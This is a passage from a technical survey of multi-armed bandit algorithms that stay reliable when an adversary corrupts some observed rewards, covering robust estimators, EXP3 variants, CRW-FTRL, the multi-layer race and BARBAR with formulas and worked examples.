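If one arm's median moves up by 0.066 and the other's moves down by the same amount, a gap of 0.13 disappears. A better estimator would not help, because the adversary can make the two arms' observations identical in distribution by adding false rewards to each arm wherever the other arm's density is higher. With a gap of 0.13, this takes 5 percent of the observations. None of the false rewards needs to be unusually large, so a search for extreme values would not find them.

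The adversary is more powerful if it can see the clean rewards and choose which to replace. It can then turn low rewards into high ones, which moves the median to the (1/2 + ε)-quantile of the clean rewards. The table gives the gap that two unit-variance Gaussian arms must exceed before any learner can tell them apart.

| Contamination ε | Median shift, random replacement | Gap needed, random replacement | Gap needed, adversary chooses which rewards to replace |
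|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.013 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| 5% | 0.066 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| 20% | 0.32 | 0.64 | 1.05 |

Altschuler and colleagues study best-arm identification, in which the learner tries to identify the best arm with as few pulls as possible and lost rewards don't count. They rank arms by their clean medians. One of their examples is a survey of academic salaries, which range from zero to perhaps $1 million. False answers from 10 percent of respondents could move the average by about $100,000, but they would move the median much less because most salaries are fairly close to it.

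Their algorithm is arm elimination with medians in place of averages. It starts with a period of pure exploration, because the confidence bounds for the median hold only above a minimum sample size. The number of pulls it needs depends on the effective gap, which is the true gap minus the largest possible shift of each of the two medians:

$$\tilde\Delta(a)=\Delta(a)-U(a)-U(a^*).$$

The learner needs about 1/Δ̃² pulls of each worse arm, up to logarithmic factors, and a matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can do much better. For two Gaussian arms with a gap of 0.2 and 5 percent random contamination, the effective gap Δ̃ is 0.068, so the learner needs nearly nine times as many pulls as it would with clean rewards. If the adversary can choose which rewards to replace, the effective gap is negative and the task is impossible.

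Some faster algorithms for clean rewards do not carry over to contaminated ones. They can drop the best arm as long as a nearly equal one remains, because on clean data the small losses from successive rounds add up to a small total. Under contamination, every comparison adds an unavoidable error, so the algorithm must keep the best arm until it has eliminated all clearly worse arms.

### Trimmed and shorth means

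Niss and Tewari keep the structure of UCB and replace the average with one of two robust means. The trimmed mean drops the smallest fraction α and the largest fraction α of the rewards and averages the rest. The shorth mean averages the rewards in the shortest interval that contains a fraction 1 − α of them. It discards fewer rewards and can remove a cluster of moderate outliers on one side that trimming would miss.

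They assume that clean rewards are sub-Gaussian with parameter σ, which means that their tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. If α is at least the true contamination ε, the trimmed mean after n pulls satisfies

$$|\hat\mu-\mu|\le\frac{\sigma}{1-2\alpha}\Bigl(\sqrt{\frac{4\log t}{n}}+4\alpha\sqrt{6\log t}\Bigr)$$

with probability at least 1 − 4/t², for any t ≥ n. The first term is the random error. The second limits the effect of false rewards that survive the trimming. A surviving false reward can't exceed every clean reward, because all those trimmed from the top would then have to be false as well, and there would be more false rewards than the model permits. The largest clean reward is in turn unlikely to be more than σ√(6 log t) above the mean.

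The second term does not shrink with n. For σ = 1, α = 0.05 and t = 10,000, it is about 1.65. The same adversary could shift the median of a Gaussian by 0.126, one thirteenth as much. Much of the difference arises because the proof assumes each surviving outlier is as large as the largest clean reward.

Their algorithm, crUCB, adds only the random error to each arm's estimate when it computes the scores. The second term is the same for all arms, so including it would not change their order. If the contamination is small enough, the regret on clean rewards is at most

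$$8\sigma_0\sqrt{KT\log T}+15\sum_a\Delta(a),$$

where σ₀ is an upper bound on σ that the learner knows. The intermediate steps also give a logarithmic bound, because the learner pulls each worse arm at most 64σ₀² log T / Δ² + 15 times in expectation.

"Small enough" is a severe condition. For rewards bounded by b and a smallest gap of Δ_min, the versions with the trimmed and the shorth mean require, respectively,

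$$\varepsilon\le\alpha\le\frac{\Delta_{\min}}{4(\Delta_{\min}+4b)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\varepsilon\le\alpha\le\frac{\Delta_{\min}}{4(\Delta_{\min}+9b)}.$$

With a gap of 0.2 and b = 1, these limits are about 1.2 percent and 0.5 percent. Since the share of false rewards must stay below the limit at every moment, the first 83 rewards of each arm must all be clean under the first limit, and the first 183 under the second. If the rewards are unbounded, a multiple of σ₀√(6 log T) replaces b, so the tolerated share shrinks as T grows.

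Some condition on ε is necessary, because enough contamination makes two arms look identical. For a gap of 0.2, this takes 20 percent contamination if the adversary corrupts only one arm and 10 percent if it corrupts both, so the theorem leaves out a wide range of ε where learning may still be possible. Niss and Tewari give another bound for larger ε, with a term proportional to εT, but it is too loose to help much in this range. With 5 percent contamination, σ₀ = 0.5 and T = 10,000, that term allows a loss of 3.7 per round, although the loss cannot exceed 1 per round when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

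The simulations are more encouraging. Each arm gave a rating from 0 to 10, with a mean of 9 for the best arm and 8 for the others. A false rating replaced the true one with probability 5 or 10 percent, far above the theorem's limit of 0.6 percent or less for these arms. This contamination affected both versions of crUCB only slightly, and they did better than ordinary UCB, EXP3 and two algorithms designed to handle both stochastic and adversarial rewards. Misjudging α made little difference, but overestimating σ raised the regret noticeably. The results are averages over only ten runs, and Niss and Tewari acknowledge that their simulated adversary was much simpler than the one in their model.

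### HuberUCB and CRIMED

Two later algorithms deal with random contamination and get closer to the theoretical limits. HuberUCB, by Basu and colleagues, allows clean rewards with heavy tails as long as their variance is finite and the learner knows a bound on it. It uses Huber's estimator, a compromise between the mean and the median. The mean is the value m that minimizes the sum of the squared distances (X − m)², and the median minimizes the sum of the absolute distances. Huber's estimator minimizes the sum of

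$$f_\tau(X-m)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12(X-m)^2 & \text{if }|X-m|\le\tau,\\ \tau|X-m|-\tfrac12\tau^2 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The penalty is linear beyond the threshold τ, so a reward of one million affects the estimate no more than a reward just past τ. The estimator was already known for heavy-tailed bandits, but Basu and colleagues point out that the parameters chosen earlier did not protect it against outliers.

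The lower bound on regret replaces the gap Δ with a corrupted gap, Δ(1 − ε) − 2εσ, which is 0.09 for Δ = 0.2, σ = 1 and ε = 0.05. HuberUCB has logarithmic regret. For arms whose gap is below σ, its regret is of order Δσ² log T divided by the square of a gap corrected for corruption. If that corrected gap is also 0.09, the regret is about five times what it would be without corruption.

Computing the exact estimate requires a pass over all past rewards in every round. A faster version, SeqHuberUCB, computes the exact estimate only when the number of rounds reaches a power of two and uses an approximation in between. Its regret is of a similar order.

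CRIMED, by Agrawal and colleagues, handles only Gaussian rewards with known variance, but for these its regret matches the lower bound exactly in the limit of large T. The bound uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence an average observation gives for one distribution over another. Agrawal and colleagues take the smallest divergence, d, that an adversary can achieve by corrupting both a worse arm and an alternative version of it that would be as good as the best arm. Every algorithm that performs well on all problems of this kind must pull the worse arm at least (log T)/d times.

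The divergence is zero for gaps up to the random-replacement thresholds in the table above, so logarithmic regret is impossible there. It levels off for very large gaps, because an adversary can always make some of each arm's rewards look like the other's. With 5 percent contamination, one pull gives at most about 2.65 units of evidence, whereas a clean Gaussian pull gives Δ²/2, which has no upper limit.

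The algorithm first pulls every arm a set number of times. It then gives each arm a score that is low if the arm has few pulls or if its median is close to the highest median, and pulls the arm with the lowest score. It tolerates any ε below 1/2, provided all gaps exceed the threshold. Earlier concentration bounds for robust estimators held only for ε up to limits such as 1/7 or 1/15.

In the experiments, three arms had means of 0.8, 0.9 and 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and 1 percent of observations were corrupted. In the harsher settings, the outliers were centred on 10 for the two worse arms and on −20 for the best one. With Gaussian outliers, the means of the observed rewards were about 0.89, 0.99 and 0.79, so the best arm looked worst. Regret grew linearly for a version of the algorithm that used plain averages. It grew logarithmically for CRIMED and the algorithm of Basu and colleagues,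 and CRIMED's was lower. These tests provide little evidence about heavy contamination, since the smallest gap was about eight times the threshold for ε = 0.01.

The median can replace the mean only because a Gaussian is symmetric. It would be useless for comparing ads by clicks, since ads with click rates of 0.4 and 0.3 both have a median of 0.

CRIMED also needs to know ε or an upper bound on it. Agrawal and colleagues prove that without such a bound no learner can construct a valid confidence interval for the clean mean. The learner can't tell from the data alone whether a distant cluster of rewards is contamination or is the clean distribution, with all the other rewards corrupted.

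### Clipping the observations

A much simpler method works if the clean means lie in a known range and the noise is sub-Gaussian. Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021) note in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* that a reward far outside the range is then almost certainly corrupted, so the learner can move it to the nearest plausible value.

Suppose the means lie between 0 and 1, the noise has σ = 1, and there are 10,000 rounds. With probability 99 percent, every clean reward is within √(2 log(2,000,000)) ≈ 5.4 of its mean. The learner therefore replaces any reward above 6.4 with 6.4 and any reward below −5.4 with −5.4. This leaves the clean rewards unchanged. A false reward now adds at most 11.8 to C, even if it was originally one million, so a hundred false rewards add at most 1,180.

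Clipping turns unbounded corruption into bounded corruption, so algorithms that rely on C work again once the learner adjusts their confidence radii for the wider range of rewards. It doesn't solve the problem of a fixed share of false rewards, because C still grows in proportion to T. It also doesn't suit heavy-tailed rewards, because a fixed cutoff would clip genuine values too. Importance-weighted estimates can also be large, but the learner produces those large values itself by dividing by a small probability, and it knows how large they can get.

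### Heavy tails and corruption together

*Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (Tani and Futami, 2026) considers both heavy-tailed noise and a strong adversary whose changes add up to at most C. Each option has d known features, and its mean reward is a linear function of them. The noise in round t has a bounded moment of order 1 + q, with $\nu_t$ as the bound on its size.

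Their algorithm fits the linear function using Huber's penalty. Before applying the penalty, it divides each prediction error by a scale that increases with C and with the learner's uncertainty about the chosen option. The observations that an adversary could exploit most therefore have the least influence. If the learner knows C and every $\nu_t$, the regret is, up to logarithmic factors,

$$d\,T^{\frac{1-q}{2(1+q)}}\Bigl(\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_t\nu_t^2}+\max(1,C)\Bigr).$$

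With q = 1 the factor in T disappears, and for constant $\nu_t$ the bound is of order d√T + dC. With q = 1/2 and a million rounds the factor is 10, so with heavy tails each unit of corruption adds ten times as much to the bound.

The guarantees extend to unknown C and unknown $\nu_t$, but the learner must supply an upper bound for each. If it replaces C with a larger value $\bar C$, the regret bound contains $\bar C$ even when nothing is corrupted. If it replaces the separate $\nu_t$ with one value for all rounds, the first term of the regret bound becomes $d\,T^{1/(1+q)}$, which no longer improves when some rounds have little noise.

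Tani and Futami tested the algorithm on problems with ten features and 5,000 rounds, both without corruption and with an adversary that reversed the sign of the mean reward until it had used up 100 units of corruption. When the noise had finite variance, the algorithm had about the same regret as an earlier one designed for that case and ran several orders of magnitude faster. With infinite variance, the earlier algorithm's regret grew almost linearly even without corruption. The new algorithm's regret stayed sublinear, although corruption increased it.

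When the $\nu_t$ are constant, setting $\bar C$ = √T does not increase the order of the regret, since the corruption term then also equals $d\,T^{1/(1+q)}$. This choice is analogous to the default of √(T/K) for SE-WR, and in both cases the guarantee fails if the true C exceeds the chosen value.

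## Importance-weighted reward estimates and how corruption enters them

If $p_t(a)$ is the probability with which EXP3 pulls arm a in round t, its importance-weighted estimate of that arm's reward is

$$\hat r_t(a)=\begin{cases}\tilde r_t(a)/p_t(a)&\text{if the learner pulls arm }a,\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

When all rewards are clean, the estimate equals r/p with probability p and zero otherwise. Its average is p × r/p = r, the true reward, so it is unbiased for every p above zero.

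The importance-weighted estimate can have high variance when p, the probability of choosing the arm, is small. The estimate is r/p if the arm is chosen and 0 otherwise, where r is the reward, so for rewards between 0 and 1 it can be as large as 1/p. Its second moment (the average of its square) is p × (r/p)² = r²/p, which is at most 1/p. If p = 0.01 and the reward is always 1, the estimate is 100 in about one round out of a hundred and 0 in the others, with a standard deviation of about 10.

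### One round of EXP3

EXP3 multiplies the weight of each arm by $\exp(\eta\,\hat r_t(a))$, where η is the learning rate, and rescales the weights into probabilities. Suppose η = 0.1 and EXP3 shows the first ad with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1.

If the learner shows the second ad and the visitor clicks, the estimates are 0 for the first ad and 1/0.1 = 10 for the second. The second ad's weight grows by a factor of e¹ ≈ 2.72, from 0.1 to 0.272, while the first ad's weight stays at 0.9. After the weights are rescaled to sum to 1, the second ad's probability is 0.272/1.172 ≈ 0.23. If the learner instead shows the first ad and gets a click, the estimate for that ad is 1.11, and its probability rises from 0.90 to 0.91. A click on the second ad has a much larger effect, which compensates for the ad being shown less often.

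Many versions of EXP3 use losses, defined as 1 minus the reward. They divide the observed loss by p and reduce the weight of the pulled arm accordingly. In the analysis of the expected regret, the second moment of each arm's estimate appears multiplied by p, which cancels the factor 1/p. Every arm then contributes at most 1 per round, and the expected regret is at most

$$\frac{\log K}{\eta}+\frac{\eta KT}{2}.$$

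The bound is smallest at η = √(2 log K/(KT)), where it equals √(2KT log K). For two ads and 10,000 rounds, η is 0.0083 and the bound is 167.

### How far a sum of estimates can stray

This bound concerns the average over many runs. To know how wrong the estimates can be in a single run, one needs a concentration inequality. Hoeffding's inequality for independent draws doesn't apply, because the probabilities depend on earlier rewards. Freedman's inequality, which *Noise-Adaptive High-Probability Regret Bounds for Online Convex Optimization* (2026) gives in a convenient form, allows such dependence. Let $D_t$ be errors that average zero given the past and never exceed b in size, and let v bound the sum of their second moments given the past. Then

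$$\Pr\Bigl(\sum_{t=1}^{T}D_t\ge x\Bigr)\le\exp\Bigl(-\frac{x^2}{2(v+bx/3)}\Bigr).$$

For one arm, take $D_t=\hat r_t(a)-r_t(a)$ and suppose that 1/p never exceeds ρ. Then b = ρ and v = ρT. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for x shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated total exceeds the true total by at most

$$\sqrt{2\rho T\log(1/\delta)}+\tfrac23\,\rho\log(1/\delta).$$

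The same bound holds for errors in the other direction.

The square-root term comes from random error in the observed rewards. If the learner plays an arm with probability p, it sees about pT rewards from that arm. Their sum has random error of order √(pT), and dividing by p gives √(T/p), which is larger for rarer arms. The second term comes from the range of a single estimate and matters most when the expected number of pulls is small.

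With T = 10,000, p = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, the two terms are about 3,030 and 310. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which uses only the range, would give about 30,300, which is more than the 10,000 an arm can earn in total.

Freedman's inequality needs a limit on 1/p that is fixed in advance, but EXP3's probabilities can become extremely small. *Bias no more* (Lee, Wei and colleagues, 2020) notes that EXP3 can have linear regret with constant probability, even though its expected regret is nearly optimal.

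Suppose that over 10,000 rounds, arm A has a loss of 0 in the first half and 1 in the second, while arm B has a loss of 0.3 in the first half and 0 in the second. B is better overall, but by the middle of the run EXP3 has almost stopped pulling it. If the learner pulls B when its probability is 1/20,000, the estimated loss is 0.3 × 20,000 = 6,000. With a learning rate of η = 0.0083, this multiplies B's weight by e⁻⁵⁰. A's losses in the second half can offset only a factor of about e⁴², so the learner never returns to B and its regret is about 3,500. In runs without such a pull, the learner switches to B quickly and can do better than either arm alone, which keeps the expected regret small.

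### Implicit exploration

An older remedy, EXP3.P, adds a bonus of β/p to every reward estimate and sometimes pulls an arm uniformly at random, so that no probability gets too small. The random pulls are costly when most arms are bad. Neu (2015), in *Explore no more*, shows that a learner can do without them if it estimates the loss ℓ of the pulled arm as

$$\tilde\ell=\frac{\ell}{p+\gamma}$$

for a small constant γ. Kocák, Neu and colleagues, in *Efficient learning by implicit exploration in bandit problems with side observations*, had introduced this estimate for learners that also see the losses of some arms they didn't pull.

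The average of the new estimate is ℓp/(p + γ), which is below the true loss ℓ. With γ = 0.0042, the estimate is less than 1 percent too low on average for an arm with p = 0.5, but 81 percent too low for one with p = 0.001. Rarely pulled arms therefore look better than they are, and the learner pulls them more often than plain EXP3 would, an effect called implicit exploration.

In return, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated total loss of every arm satisfies

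$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(\tilde\ell_t(a)-\ell_t(a)\bigr)\le\frac{\log(K/\delta)}{2\gamma},$$

however small the probabilities become. The proof is short. For any z ≥ 0, z/(1 + z/2) ≤ log(1 + z). Applied to z = 2γℓ/p, this shows that exp(2γℓ̃) is at most 1 + 2γℓ/p when the learner pulls the arm. Averaging over the draw gives at most 1 + 2γℓ, which is at most exp(2γℓ). The exponential of 2γ times the accumulated error therefore has an average of at most 1, and Markov's inequality limits the probability that it is large.

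The bias adds order γKT to the regret, while the tail bound adds log(K/δ)/(2γ). Neu balances them by setting η = 2γ = √(2 log K/(KT)) and proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most

$$2\sqrt{2KT\log K}+\Bigl(\sqrt{\frac{2KT}{\log K}}+1\Bigr)\log(2/\delta).$$

For two arms, 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.01, this is about 1,600. In the bad run, the unlucky pull now produces an estimated loss of 71 instead of 6,000. The better arm's weight falls by less than half, so the learner can still return to it.

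Lee and colleagues keep the unbiased estimate but change the learning rates. Whenever 1/p for an arm passes a threshold, they raise that arm's learning rate by a small factor and set the next threshold at twice the current value of 1/p. This adds a negative term of order −ρ/(η log T) to the regret bound, where ρ is now the last threshold of the best arm. The chance error grows only with √ρ, so the negative term outweighs it once ρ is large. They also strengthen Freedman's inequality to allow a range that depends on the run, which adds logarithmic factors. Their regret bound is of order √(KL*) + K up to logarithmic factors, where L* is the total loss of the best arm, so it is small if the best arm loses little.

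### What one unit of corruption does

Suppose an adversary changes an arm's reward by c. A weak adversary must commit to the change before the draw. The change adds c/p to the estimate, but only if the arm is drawn, which happens with probability p, so the expected shift is c. Over the whole run, the expected shift in an arm's estimated total is at most C. The Freedman bound still applies to the random error if the observed rewards stay between 0 and 1.

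A strong adversary can wait to corrupt the reward until the learner pulls a rarely chosen arm. If the learner pulls that arm with probability p = 0.01, one unit of corruption in that round shifts the arm's estimated total reward by 100. The adversary therefore needs little corruption to keep a rarely shown ad looking bad.

The table compares these shifts with the random error from Freedman's inequality, for 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.01.

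| Probability of pulling the arm | Random error in the estimated total | Expected shift per unit, weak adversary | Shift per unit, strong adversary | Units a strong adversary needs to match the random error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 435 | 1 | 2 | 218 |
| 0.1 | 990 | 1 | 10 | 99 |
| 0.01 | 3,340 | 1 | 100 | 33 |
| 0.001 | 12,700 | 1 | 1,000 | 13 |

The root of the problem is small samples, which are easy to corrupt whether or not the estimator uses importance weighting. If an arm is pulled 100 times in 10,000 rounds, one unit of corruption shifts the plain average of its rewards by 0.01. It shifts the importance-weighted total by 100, which is also 0.01 per round. SE-WR limits the damage by pulling all remaining arms equally often, whereas EXP3 lets the samples of apparently bad arms stay small.

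Implicit exploration helps only a little, because it limits the shift per unit of corruption to 1/(p + γ), which can still be nearly 240 when γ = 0.0042. EXP3's guarantee for arbitrary rewards doesn't help either, because it assumes that each round's rewards don't depend on that round's draw. Yang, Hajiesmaili and colleagues (2020) prove in *Adversarial Bandits with Corruptions* that a strong adversary with a budget of order $T^{0.6}$ can push EXP3's regret to order $T^{0.95}$. Ignoring constants, a budget of about 4,000 can therefore cause a regret of about 500,000 over a million rounds.

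### A bonus that matches the possible damage

Yang and colleagues repair EXP3 by adding a bonus φ to the observed reward before dividing by p. The learner chooses a robustness parameter Γ, which should be at least C. For each arm it also keeps a number q, which starts at 1 and roughly tracks the lowest probability at which it has pulled the arm. When it pulls an arm whose probability p is below q, it uses

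$$\hat r=\frac{\tilde r+\varphi}{p},\qquad \varphi=\min\Bigl\{\Gamma\Bigl(1-\frac pq\Bigr),\,1\Bigr\},$$

and then lowers q to p or to (1 − 1/Γ)q, whichever is larger. If p is not below q, there is no bonus.

To see why this is the right amount, consider first the rounds in which φ is below 1. The bonus then adds

$$\frac{\varphi}{p}=\Gamma\Bigl(\frac1p-\frac1q\Bigr)$$

to the arm's estimated total, and q falls to p. Successive bonuses form a telescoping sum, so by the time the probability has fallen from 1 to p, the learner has added Γ/p − Γ. An adversary with a budget of at most Γ can have removed no more than Γ/p. The possible shortfall is Γ, which no longer depends on p. In rounds where φ reaches its limit of 1, the bonus covers any change the adversary could have made to that reward.

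The bonus also makes the learner overestimate its own earnings, but only by φ per round, because the learner's average over the arms multiplies each estimate by p. Since Γ(1 − p/q) ≤ Γ log(q/p), these overestimates add up to at most Γ log(1/p) for each arm, while the protection grows like 1/p. With Γ = 10 and a probability that falls to 0.01, the bonuses add at least 990 to the arm's estimated total but make the learner overestimate its earnings by at most about 46.

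The algorithm pulls a random arm from time to time, which keeps every probability above a small minimum. With Γ = C, its expected regret is of order

$$\sqrt{KT\log K}+KC\log T.$$

The corruption term is within a factor of log T of the KC that no algorithm can avoid against a strong adversary. SE-WR doesn't have this extra factor, but it requires stochastic rewards. Yang and colleagues allow any sequence of clean rewards between 0 and 1 that is fixed before the first round, but they require the observed rewards to stay in the same range and the learner to know C or an upper bound Γ on it. The corruption term grows in proportion to the Γ the learner uses, even if no reward is corrupted.

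### CRW-FTRL

Di and Gu solve a harder problem with a related idea. Each of K actions has d known features, and its clean reward is a linear function of them. An adversary picks new coefficients in every round, possibly based on the learner's past actions. A strong adversary then corrupts the observed reward.

In this setting, one observation changes the estimates for many actions, so a false reward for a rare action can also distort the estimates for common ones. The corruption also can't count as part of the adversarial rewards, because it depends on the action drawn and doesn't have to be linear in the features.

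CRW-FTRL is a form of follow-the-regularized-leader (FTRL), which chooses the probabilities that maximize the total estimated reward minus a penalty. With negative entropy as the penalty, FTRL for ordinary arms is EXP3.

CRW-FTRL gives each action i a radius $r_i$ of at least 1, which can grow during the run but never shrink. It constructs its estimates so that one unit of corruption shifts the estimate for action i by at most $3r_i$, whichever action the learner has drawn. A total corruption of C therefore shifts that estimate by at most $3Cr_i$, where $r_i$ is the final radius. Actions that share no features need a radius of about 1/p, so the estimate for a rare action remains as sensitive to corruption as before. However, a false reward for a rare action can no longer cause a large error in the estimate for an action with a small radius.

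For each action, the algorithm also adds a bonus of $\alpha r_ip_i$ to the quantity it maximizes. In the proof, the bonus subtracts α times the best action's final radius from the regret. Corruption adds at most 3C times that radius, and random error adds at most L/η times it, where L is a logarithmic factor. Setting α = 3C + L/η cancels both.

The cost of the bonus comes from the growth of the radii. Each increase costs at most a multiple of $p_i$ times the increase. If $r_i$ = 1/p, these products add up to about log(1/p), just as the bonuses of Yang and colleagues do. For d features, the total is of order d log(dT), and with high probability the regret is, up to logarithmic factors, at most

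$$\sqrt{dT\log K}+dC.$$

The best earlier bound, by Liu and colleagues (2024), was √(d³T) + dC. The dC term is unavoidable up to logarithmic factors, although Liu and colleagues had already reduced it to √d C against a weak adversary. An ordinary bandit with K arms corresponds to d of about K, so in that case the result matches that of Yang and colleagues up to logarithmic factors. The result also allows the clean rewards to react to the learner's past choices, and it holds with high probability rather than only on average.

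Di and Gu assume that the learner knows C and T, that the action set is finite, and that clean rewards, noise and each corruption are at most 1 in absolute value. For an infinite action set, they use a fine grid of actions and obtain a regret bound of d√T + dC. The number of grid points grows exponentially with d, so the method is not computationally efficient.

The constants are also large. With ten features, 100 actions, a million rounds and δ = 0.01, the explicit bound is about 1.9 million even when C = 0, close to the maximum possible regret of 2 million. Each unit of corruption adds 1,100 to the bound. The result settles how regret grows with d, T and C, but the bound is barely informative for runs of this length.

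### Confidence intervals after the run

An experimenter may want to estimate the arms' means from a bandit run's data. The usual confidence intervals require each arm's average reward to be approximately normally distributed. This can fail even without corruption, because earlier rewards influence how often the learner pulls each arm.

Halder, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Bandits using Regularization*, use a sufficient condition that the ratio of each arm's average probability of being pulled to a fixed target must tend to 1. They call this stability, but it differs from the stability that CORRAL needs from its base learners. EXP3 doesn't satisfy the condition because, if two arms are equally good, nothing determines how it divides its pulls between them, and the split can differ from run to run. Halder and colleagues prove that no algorithm whose regret is always at most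 a constant times √T can satisfy it.

Regularized EXP3 adds a penalty of −λ log p for each arm, where p is the probability of pulling that arm, and keeps every p above a minimum ε. The penalty rises steeply as p approaches zero. It also makes the best way to divide pulls unique, so three equally good arms, for instance, each get a third. Without corruption, these changes multiply the regret only by powers of log T.

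With corruption, the arm averages remain asymptotically normal around the clean means if C is at most $KT^\beta$ for some β below 1/2. Here C is the sum over rounds of the largest change to any arm's reward, as for a weak adversary. A limit near √T makes sense because the average for an arm that receives most of the T pulls has a standard error of order 1/√T, and corruption can shift that average by about C/T. The shift is negligible compared with the standard error only if C grows more slowly than √T.

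The simulations provide limited support. In 1,000 runs of 100,000 rounds on three arms, with no corruption mentioned, the intervals covered the true means about as often as they should. But Halder and colleagues report using a minimum probability of (log T)³/√T, which is about 4.8 for this T. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the actual setting must have been different.

The learner has to choose β before the run because λ and ε depend on it, and tolerating more corruption requires more pulls of bad arms. The main term of the regret bound is $2KT^{1/2+\beta}$, which is 2√T per unit of corruption tolerated. For two arms, a million rounds and β = 1/4, the learner can tolerate about 63 units, and this term is about 126,000, which is more than the 100,000 that choosing arms at random would lose with a gap of 0.2.

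## Single algorithms that adapt to unknown corruption

SE-WR, the bonus of Yang and colleagues and CRW-FTRL all need C, or an upper bound on it, before the first round. EXP3 does not, but it has no log T / Δ guarantee. Several algorithms have such a guarantee without knowing C, but only against a weak adversary, which fixes its changes before the learner draws an arm. These algorithms all choose arms at random, so the adversary must spend most of its corruption budget on rewards that the learner never uses.

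### Diluting the corruption

Lykouris and colleagues begin with a learner that is given C but, unlike SE-WR, incurs little extra regret if the rewards are clean. It runs a slow and a fast copy of arm elimination, each with its own averages and pull counts. In each round, it picks the slow copy with probability 1/C and the fast copy otherwise. The chosen copy pulls its next arm in rotation, and only that copy records the reward.

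If the adversary changes rewards by $c_t$ in round t, the change reaches the slow copy with probability 1/C, so the slow copy's expected total corruption is at most $\sum_t c_t/C\le 1$. The rounds are not independent, because the adversary can react to earlier draws, but a Freedman-type inequality still applies. The second moments sum to at most 2, so with probability at least 1 − δ the slow copy receives at most ln(1/δ) + 3 units of corruption. For C = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, this is 7.6 units. The slow copy's confidence radius then needs a corruption term of only 2 log(8KT/δ)/n, which does not depend on C.

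The fast copy uses the ordinary radius and has no protection against corruption, so when the slow copy drops an arm, the fast copy drops it too. If this leaves the fast copy without any arms, the learner plays an arm that the slow copy still has. On clean rewards, both copies find the best arm at the usual speed, and the regret is about twice that of plain elimination. COBE, a master algorithm described in a later section, uses the same dilution.

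### The multi-layer race

A learner that doesn't know C can't set the probability 1/C. The multi-layer race therefore runs about log₂ T copies, called layers, and picks layer ℓ with probability $2^{-\ell}$. The small probability left over goes to layer 1. In a run of a million rounds there are about 20 layers. Layer 1 acts in half of the rounds and layer 10 in one out of 1,024. All layers use the same confidence radius,

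$$\sqrt{\frac Ln}+\frac Ln,\qquad L=\log\frac{4KT\log T}{\delta},$$

and differ only in how often they act. Every layer with $2^\ell\ge C$ receives at most one unit of corruption on average. Whatever C is, the layers from some point on are safe, and the learner never has to find out where that point is.

Arms eliminated in a slower layer are also eliminated in all faster ones, but not the reverse, because an adversary may have caused a faster layer to eliminate a good arm. If the learner picks a layer with no arms left, it plays an arm from the fastest layer that still has one.

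On clean rewards, each layer adds regret of order log T / Δ for each worse arm. With log T layers, the total per worse arm is of order log² T / Δ, a factor of log T more than for UCB.

The cost of corruption depends on the fastest safe layer, which acts about once in C rounds. This layer drops a worse arm after pulling it about log T / Δ² times. Since it rotates among up to K arms, it needs up to K times as many turns, and its turns are about C rounds apart. In the meantime, the adversary may have made all the faster layers drop the best arm, and they may then pull the worse arm in every round. The regret from this is of order

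$$\underbrace{C}_{\text{rounds per turn}}\times\underbrace{K\,\frac{\log T}{\Delta^2}}_{\text{turns needed}}\times\underbrace{\Delta}_{\text{loss per round}}=\frac{KC\log T}{\Delta}.$$

This is why the bound multiplies C by K/Δ. Summed over the worse arms, the bound on the expected regret is of order

$$\sum_{a\ne a^*}\frac{KC+\log T}{\Delta(a)}\,\log(KT).$$

Counting the pulls more carefully removed the factor 1/Δ from the corruption term for SE-WR, but Lykouris and colleagues point out that this does not work for the race. The safe layer receives almost no corruption, so the extra regret comes from the time that layer needs to finish, which is long when the gap Δ is small, even if no rewards are corrupted.

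In the earlier example, the two arms have means of 0.9 and 0.7, there are a million rounds, and δ = 0.01, so L is about 23.5. If the averages equal their expected values, a layer needs about 2,800 pulls of each arm to separate the two. For C = 10, the safe layer is layer 4, which acts once in 16 rounds and separates the arms after about 90,000 rounds. The regret could reach 18,000 by then. For C = 1,000, the safe layer is layer 10, which would need 5.7 million rounds, so the argument gives no useful bound on the regret in a run of one million. SE-WR, which was given C, had a regret of about 4,600 under an attack of this size.

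The argument is pessimistic because the term L/n allows a layer to absorb more than 20 units of corruption, not just one, so some of the layers counted as lost would survive in practice. Lykouris and colleagues also refine the bound so that the regret from arm a depends only on the corruption of that arm or of the best arm, whichever is larger. The attacks described earlier mostly falsify the best arm's rewards, so the refinement changes little against them.

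### BARBAR

Gupta and colleagues replace the layers with epochs of growing length and obtain a bound in which C is added to the log T terms instead of multiplying them. Their algorithm is called BARBAR, for "Bandit Algorithm with Robustness: Bad Arms get Recourse". It never eliminates an arm for good. At the start of epoch m it has an estimate $\hat\Delta_i^{m-1}$ of each arm's gap from the epoch before (all estimates start at 1), and it plans

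$$n_i^m=\frac{\lambda}{(\hat\Delta_i^{m-1})^2}\ \text{ pulls of arm } i,\qquad N_m=\sum_i n_i^m,\qquad \lambda=1024\,\ln\frac{8K\log_2T}{\delta}.$$

In each of the $N_m$ rounds of the epoch, it pulls arm i with probability $n_i^m/N_m$. At the end it divides the total observed reward $S_i$ of each arm by the planned number of pulls and computes new gap estimates:

$$r_i^m=\frac{S_i}{n_i^m},\qquad r_*^m=\max_i\Bigl(r_i^m-\frac{\hat\Delta_i^{m-1}}{16}\Bigr),\qquad \hat\Delta_i^m=\max\bigl(2^{-m},\,r_*^m-r_i^m\bigr).$$

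The arm that looks best always has the smallest allowed gap estimate, $2^{-m}$, so its planned pulls quadruple each epoch. After each epoch, the algorithm discards all data except the gap estimates.

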